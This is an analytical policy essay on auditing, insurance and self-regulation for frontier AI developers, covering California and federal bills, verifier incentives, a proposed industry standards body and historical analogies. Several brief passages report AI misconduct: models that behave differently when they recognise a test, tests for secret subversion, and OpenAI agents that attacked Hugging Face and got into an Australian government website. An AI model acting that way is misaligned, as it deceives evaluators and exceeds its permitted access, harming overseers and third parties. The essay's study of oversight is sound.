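An early version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's idea. It would have protected developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 gives developers much less protection. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. In the hospital example, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the hospital could argue that the auditor had missed the danger.

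SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating verifiers. Verifiers may charge the company they assess at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. They must be free of the company's control and report on their methods to the agency and the legislature each year. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and their reports must state any limits on the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

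The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor of OpenAI who hopes to work there later therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

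Apollo's work for OpenAI may not count as a covered audit, since no California law requires a developer to prove that its models aren't secretly subversive. An audit of whether OpenAI follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish would probably count, but none of the four November agreements includes such an audit.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was building its own auditing system before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the laws, because neither requires it to buy an audit.

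The state is already considering stronger measures. On September 18, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027 and to complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A group of experts that included Hadfield then recommended making independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state would set the minimum standards and could order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to enact these recommendations.

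Illinois and Connecticut have gone further than California in their laws. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. Connecticut has created a pilot program that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. LawAI explains that certification by these verifiers would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, which would make auditing compulsory at the national level. The bill developed from the June discussion draft and sorts developers into two levels.

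The federal bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. California's heavier duties depend on revenue alone, so a company that spends billions on training but sells almost nothing could escape them. The federal bill would cover that company once its revenue passed $50 million.

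According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would require large developers to have an independent audit every year to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their safeguards are good enough. An auditor who checks only compliance has to pass a company that carefully follows a weak framework. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", in the words of a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

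An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could revoke the license of one that lied in a material way or lost its independence. Verifiers would report to federal officials, but it is less clear what those officials could do about a bad report. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

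### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law. States can demand more than a federal law does if that law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. For example, if federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor.

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. Section 9(b) of the narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and protect minors, as Broadband Breakfast's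 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. That exception would probably have allowed California's nuisance suit against OpenAI.

On November 19, Trahan proposed turning Section 9(b) into a floor, so that a state law that protected the public more than the federal one would stand. She has published a summary of the proposal but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

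Two laws are harder to compare when they differ in more than a deadline. Suppose a state required two audits a year by an auditor the developer chose, while federal law required one by an auditor the government chose. The state's audits would be more frequent but possibly less honest. Unless the final bill explained how to compare them, a court would have to decide which law protected people more, and developers might have to obey both until it did.

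Technology companies want to avoid this kind of uncertainty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and depends on the group's own assumptions, so it is poor evidence about the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

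Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass by early January, it expires with the current Congress and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

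A floor should be easier to pass in that House than a ceiling. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A veto is a real possibility because the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has since preferred a voluntary accord. Democrats also have not decided which committees will handle AI.

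The audits have broader support than the preemption clause. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both favored disclosure and outside auditing. In 2025, by contrast, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. If the preemption clause delays the bill, Illinois's audit requirement could take effect before any federal one.

### Choosing the most lenient verifier

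LawAI objects that under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them. Suppose a strict verifier would delay a release by four weeks and a lenient one by one week. If each week is worth $50 million to the developer, the lenient verifier saves it $150 million, more than enough to outweigh even a large difference in fees.

Supporters of licensing answer that a lenient verifier risks losing its license. How strong that threat is depends on how many clients the verifier has. Say a verifier has n clients, each worth the same amount, V, over the coming years. One of them has unsafe controls and will leave if the verifier reports this. An honest verifier keeps the other clients, worth (n − 1)V. A lenient one keeps everything, nV, unless the government catches it and takes away its license, which happens with probability p. Leniency therefore pays if

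(1 − p)nV > (n − 1)V

which simplifies to p < 1/n.

The government can keep a verifier with 20 clients honest by catching slightly more than one in 20 of its lenient reports, but it would have to catch more than half if the verifier had only two clients. Frontier AI looks much more like the two-client case, because so few companies train the most capable models. Competition among several verifiers would leave each with even fewer clients.

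A fine or a ban on the verifier's managers would strengthen the threat. So would long contracts that a developer could not end after a bad report. But the government would still need a way to detect leniency before a disaster reveals it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat faced the same problem with factories. Polluting plants had to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

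The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the pollution measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors in the new system earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the second measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors alone.

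Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment might see a much smaller effect.

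The conflict of interest is almost the same in AI. A developer could pay into a public fund, and the state could assign a verifier and pay it the same fee whatever it found. In the calculation above, the verifier would then no longer lose a client by reporting honestly. California's experts recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, according to CalMatters. They also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, so they apparently expected companies to keep paying auditors.

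Rechecking is harder to carry over from emissions testing to AI. Two honest teams measuring soot from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but equally honest teams looking for secret subversion in the same model may choose different tests and disagree. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, as UA.News notes in describing earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI. A state could still recheck the simpler parts by having a second team rerun a sample of the tests, confirm that monitoring was switched on, or compare incident logs with what the developer reported.

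Random assignment also works best with many auditors who can all do the job. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have different specialties, and a developer would object to opening its systems to an organization that also worked for a rival. So a state might have to choose among two or three qualified teams for each task. The state could still take the choice away from the developer, which probably accounted for most of the effect in Gujarat.

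### Insurance as oversight

LawAI would replace developer-paid verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A verifier may lose nothing by misjudging a developer, whereas an insurer loses its own money.

Suppose every frontier developer had to carry $10 billion of insurance. If an insurer thinks a developer has a one in 200 chance each year of causing a loss that large, it needs an annual premium of at least $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $25 million a year. An insurer that wanted the developer's business could pretend the risk was one in 1,000 and charge $10 million, but it would lose $40 million a year on average.

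The insurer might not notice its mistake for a long time. If the chance of a claim is one in 200 each year, there is a 95% chance of ten years without one, during which the careless insurer would look efficient beside the careful, more expensive one. Car insurers can correct their prices because they see thousands of accidents a year. Insurers of frontier models would have to rely on tests and judgment, as verifiers do.

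Insurance also has the same gaps that Shavell identified in liability. An insurer has little reason to worry about attacks that nobody can trace to a model, or about the part of a loss above $10 billion. For a developer with $100 billion in assets, the policy would mainly give an outsider a reason to inspect.

An insurer could still be a useful outsider. It would probably hire organizations like Apollo or METR to examine a developer before selling it a policy, and it would want them to find every problem. It could also refuse to insure a developer that hid its internal tests. If the law made insurance a condition of training frontier models, that refusal would give a private company the power to stop training, which California has so far left with developers.

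## An industry standards body and its models in finance, nuclear power and chemicals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), through which companies would set and police their own standards. Insurers and licensed verifiers, by contrast, would judge developers from outside the industry. Stockbrokers, nuclear power companies and chemical manufacturers all built self-regulatory bodies decades ago, and some worked much better than others.

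### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Developers would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the federal government would oversee it.

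1. The body sets benchmarks and updates them as models improve. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. Its developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body tests it for hacking ability, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
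4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

A threshold based on test scores would catch a developer that reached the frontier with little computing power, while California's threshold could miss such a developer. But developers could game it, as they could the trigger in the slowdown contract. Hassabis wants the body to replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write its own tests that developers have not seen.

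Because the review comes only before release, it would miss incidents during internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that it would cover Chinese models sold to Americans, but not a model that a government built for its own military.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year.

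### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have confirmed little else. The body's reported name, functions and timetable come from unnamed people who spoke to one publication, and other reports mostly repeat its account.

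According to those people, the three companies were already talking before Amodei published his September essay (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned functions:

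- supporting outside organizations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third function could be especially useful because the White House accord directs companies to work with an outside auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor must see. SAFA could specify, for example, that an auditor gets four weeks with each model and access to its incident logs. Anyone who knew what access the auditor had received could then tell whether a company had kept its promise.

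The planners have not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has too few resources to test them thoroughly.

According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, about becoming SAFA's chief executive. But 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the companies had not formally contacted some of the people on their list. Two possible scientific advisers would have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might want SAFA's accreditation as an auditor, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

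### The missing public partner

The companies originally wanted a federal partner. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan for a body under the SEC, the federal securities regulator, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

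The White House reportedly told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. That gives Zuckerberg and Huang something close to a veto, since no consensus is possible while they object. Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a federal role later.

Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models are capable enough. The planners had not decided who could be a member.

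As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On December 4, he backed voluntary AI principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles are separate from SAFA, and their backers did not design them as a basis for regulation.

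### FINRA and the power to expel

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private nonprofit funded by its members, but much of its power comes from statute. With few exceptions, federal law requires firms that trade securities with the American public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend and expel its members, and an expelled firm can usually no longer do that business.

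Compulsory membership matters because strict rules cost money. Suppose Developer A releases three models a year, and a SAFA review delays each by four weeks. If each week of delay costs A $50 million, membership costs it $600 million a year. If SAFA's approval brings in only $400 million a year from customers who value it, A will leave. SAFA could keep A by shortening the review, but then it would learn less about the models. If the law allowed only members to sell models in the United States, A would accept the delay to protect a much larger business.

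The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA punishes. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm in a fast-track case before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that a private body probably could not expel a firm on its own authority when the law requires firms to belong to it. An AI body that could shut a developer out of the market would therefore probably need a public agency above it.

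FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works with securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved it. A self-regulatory body can go easy on the companies that fund it even when it has the power to discipline them.

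FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that this is enough, because public representatives can develop conflicts of interest too. They propose funding the writing of AI safety standards entirely from outside the industry and having developers pay for shared testing equipment.

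### Nuclear inspectors from rival plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the companies expected another serious accident to turn the public against every plant in the country, so even a well-run company could lose its business because of another company's mistake.

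INPO sends teams to each plant, including engineers borrowed from other plants. They watch operators at work, interview staff and rate the plant's performance. The ratings are confidential, but INPO's president showed them to the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting. An executive with a badly run plant had to face peers who knew about it and whose companies might suffer for it. The industry's own insurance company required INPO membership and charged less for plants with good ratings.

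This pressure did not always work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's leaders a harsh letter about its management, and its two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends heavily on the possibility that the NRC will step in.

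Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline cannot be attributed to INPO alone.

Confidentiality made it easier for plants to admit mistakes, but it left the public with little information. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. SAFA would have to make a similar choice about incident reports.

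AI developers already bear the consequences of each other's mistakes to some extent. In November 2026, the Australian government published recommendations from its review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. On the same day, it announced plans for mandatory safety rules for every frontier developer operating in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's mistake may therefore cost Google and Anthropic money.

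But most American nuclear companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so an engineer could show a neighboring company how to prevent an accident without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses. If SAFA's inspectors came from rival developers, they would see a competitor's next product before its release. Inspectors from independent organizations would lack some of the practical knowledge that made INPO's visits effective.

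### Chemical companies without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But they reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check the reports, and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

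*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether the program reduced pollution. American law requires many factories to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

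Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A company could apparently join to improve its reputation without doing much to earn it.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the program and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

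However, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Even a weak program can help companies avoid losses of their own. By the same logic, SAFA might do a lot to prevent theft of model weights, which every developer wants to avoid, and much less to delay profitable releases that are dangerous mainly to other people.

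The chemical association eventually required outside certification, from 2005.

### How the planned AI body compares

Four features separated the stronger bodies from the weak one. Fear of a shared disaster was not one of them, since the chemical industry had Bhopal just as the nuclear industry had Three Mile Island. The table shows SAFA's score for each feature, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully present), based on the reported plans.

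| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members cannot easily leave | Law requires membership | Insurance requires membership | Companies could leave the association | 0 |
| Someone outside the company inspects it | FINRA's examiners | INPO's staff and engineers from other plants | Companies reported on themselves | 1 |
| Poor performers pay for it | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Embarrassment, higher premiums | Nothing in practice | 0 |
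| A public regulator backs the body | The SEC supervises it | The NRC can close plants | Regulators enforced pollution law, not the codes | 1 |

SAFA gets one point for inspection because it would support outside testers and set qualifications for auditors. It would get two if members had to admit those testers and auditors. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year agreements that bind a developer to provide money and access, including to internal models. Without such an agreement, a developer that disliked an auditor's questions could withdraw both at once. If the three founders funded SAFA equally, one founder's withdrawal would remove a third of its budget.

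Giving SAFA the point for public backing is generous, because no agency would supervise it. But the European Commission can fine a developer and order a model off the market, and California can sue, so a developer might cooperate with SAFA to avoid trouble with either. Responsible Care had roughly the same kind of backing, but that was not enough.

SAFA's total is therefore 2 out of 8. The companies may not have finished designing it, and Stan notes that the reports do not explain what enforcement powers it would have.

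The founders could raise the score without waiting for Congress. Each could sign a contract with SAFA that guarantees inspection, allows fines and requires two years' notice before leaving. If a member broke the contract, SAFA could be the plaintiff, though its directors would have to be willing to sue the companies that fund it. Insurers and large customers could also insist on membership. A federal supervisor would require the government's cooperation, and compulsory membership would require a statute.

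### Would SAFA shut out competitors?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies deciding who writes them. According to 李, people discussing SAFA have raised similar worries about barriers to entry, particularly for open-weight developers.

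Hassabis's proposal answers part of this. It exempts any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and gives open-source developers representation on the board. A small company would face the tests only once its model matched the leading models' capabilities, when exempting it for its size would make little sense.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models. SAFA could require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, and open-weight developers can't do that once people have downloaded the model. The rule might still be justified, but it would favor the founders' way of doing business, and open-weight developers should have a say before SAFA adopts it. The reported plan seems to leave them out of the first round and apply the standards to them later.

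Leaving them out would also weaken SAFA. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. SAFA could test every model from its three founders and still miss one almost as capable. A government supervisor with the power to reject unfair rules would help with the competition problem, as one does in finance. It would also reduce the founders' antitrust risk if SAFA ever coordinated a slowdown.

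### Would it delay legislation?

A self-regulatory body gives legislators a reason to wait. They can tell voters that the industry is dealing with the problem, and companies can ask for time to let their own system work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" for making them mandatory. Hassabis's proposal sets no date and makes the tests mandatory only after someone has judged them effective. SAFA, as reported, has no government partner to make that judgment.

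The plan has not stopped all efforts to legislate. Australia announced its mandatory rules more than six weeks after the reports about SAFA. A week later, the experts who proposed compulsory testing in California also recommended that the state have the power to cap the use of AI to build its successors (Random Lengths News). Neither proposal is law yet, and we can't infer from them what Congress would have done without SAFA.

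Supporters can also point to nuclear power, where INPO worked alongside the NRC without replacing it. SAFA could try out tests and reporting rules for a year, and a legislature could then adopt the ones that worked. This would help only if SAFA published its results, including the failures.

A legislature could guard against delay by setting a deadline now. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to take government-approved tests from January 2028 unless it belongs to an industry body that a public agency has certified as having inspectors and real penalties. The companies would have about a year to build such a body, and if they failed, the testing requirement would take effect without another vote.

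## Professional norms among AI researchers and engineers

Professional norms apply to individual researchers and engineers, unlike the rules of a body such as SAFA, which would bind the companies they work for. Doctors and civil engineers who violate their professions' norms can face penalties that end their careers, while an AI researcher who ignores her field's norms mostly risks losing her colleagues' respect.

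### How professions enforce their norms

In July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. A change during construction hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's supports. The engineers approved the change without checking whether the supports could bear the load. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licenses of the two engineers responsible. They argued on appeal that steel fabricators customarily designed such connections, but the court held that an engineer who seals the plans cannot pass the responsibility to someone else.

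The board could punish the engineers regardless of their employer's opinion, because only a licensed engineer may approve such plans. Doctors answer to similar state boards. Engineers also have a duty that overrides loyalty to their employer. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer whose employer overrules her in a way that endangers life must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

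Courts give medical norms further force. In a malpractice suit, they have traditionally asked whether the doctor did what competent doctors customarily do. In other businesses, custom is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care. After two tugs lost their barges in a storm in 1928, the tug owners pointed out that few tugs carried a working radio, which would have warned the crews. A federal appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

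AI researchers and engineers don't need a license to train a model or approve its release, and no board can bar them from the field. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, asks software engineers to act in the public interest and report dangers. It acknowledges that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". ACM can expel members who violate its separate code of ethics, but they can keep their jobs and go on building models.

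American courts have also generally declined to treat programmers as professionals in malpractice suits. Someone injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which a jury can find the whole industry's precautions inadequate. For now, that is probably better for the public than a malpractice standard, which would be based on developers' present habits.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

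A code might still influence people who face no penalty for breaking it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then responded to 11 situations drawn from real dilemmas, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

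The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, the participant could either copy company data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. About 10% of the professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, compared with 11% of those who did not see it.

This experiment is weaker evidence against codes of ethics than it looks. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points nearly half the time, and the researchers' correction for testing 11 situations made a miss more likely. The participants also reported what they would do, with no job or deadline at stake. Several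 earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

Familiar scandals may influence people more than lists of principles do. One situation in the study resembled Volkswagen's use of software that cut its diesel cars' emissions only during tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned that scandal had been willing to write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The researchers did not control which students knew about Volkswagen, so those who did may have been more careful people. Still, a developer could test at little expense whether teaching its engineers about the attack on Hugging Face works better than giving them a list of principles.

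### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the 1970s, biologists showed that researchers can restrain themselves before any law requires it. They had learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Some worried about experiments that would put genes from animal tumor viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed one he had planned in 1971 after a colleague objected.

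In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee's members said they would hold off too. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to end experiments he had already begun, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

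Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. But biologists earned credit by publishing, so a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the result or reveal the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a forbidden training run without telling anyone. The moratorium was also easy to follow because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months.

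The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments ended at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from abroad, debated what should replace it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day they agreed on a statement that allowed work to resume with safeguards but still ruled out some experiments. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the original request to stop.

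### Grant conditions replace the norm

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories that received federal money. Detailed guidelines followed in June 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, from standard laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing.

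Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time and later wrote the history cited above, preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law. He counted on scientists' sense of professional obligation and their fear of losing grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In January 1979, NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli* after experiments caused no harm.

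NIH withheld funding even over small lapses. In 1977, it withheld recombinant DNA funds from Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor, because his promise to follow the guidelines missed the November 15 deadline. Thomas had given the form to Harvard on November 2, but it did not reach NIH until December 9 (Dahl, 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). NIH noticed only because an environmental group had asked it to investigate his work.

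In a more serious case, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without approval from his university or NIH. NIH withheld $162,283 and attached conditions to his other grants. The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982) upheld the penalty and rejected his defense that the genes had added no risk. NIH didn't have to wait for an injury or prove a financial loss, as a plaintiff usually would. The National Science Foundation also made the guidelines a condition of its grants, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021).

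A grant condition works much like the contracts described earlier, because the funder can stop paying. Governments have less of this power over frontier developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers. Governments could still attach safety conditions to their contracts and to computing time for academic researchers. But a developer with $40 billion in revenue could give up a $200 million contract more easily than a biologist could give up her only grant.

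Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar would succeed in later disputes, which he thought involved more economic self-interest and deeper ethical conflict. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to pause their work and that a funder can enforce their rules afterwards. It cannot show that a professional norm would prevent a disaster, because the danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be small. By 2004, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

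### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

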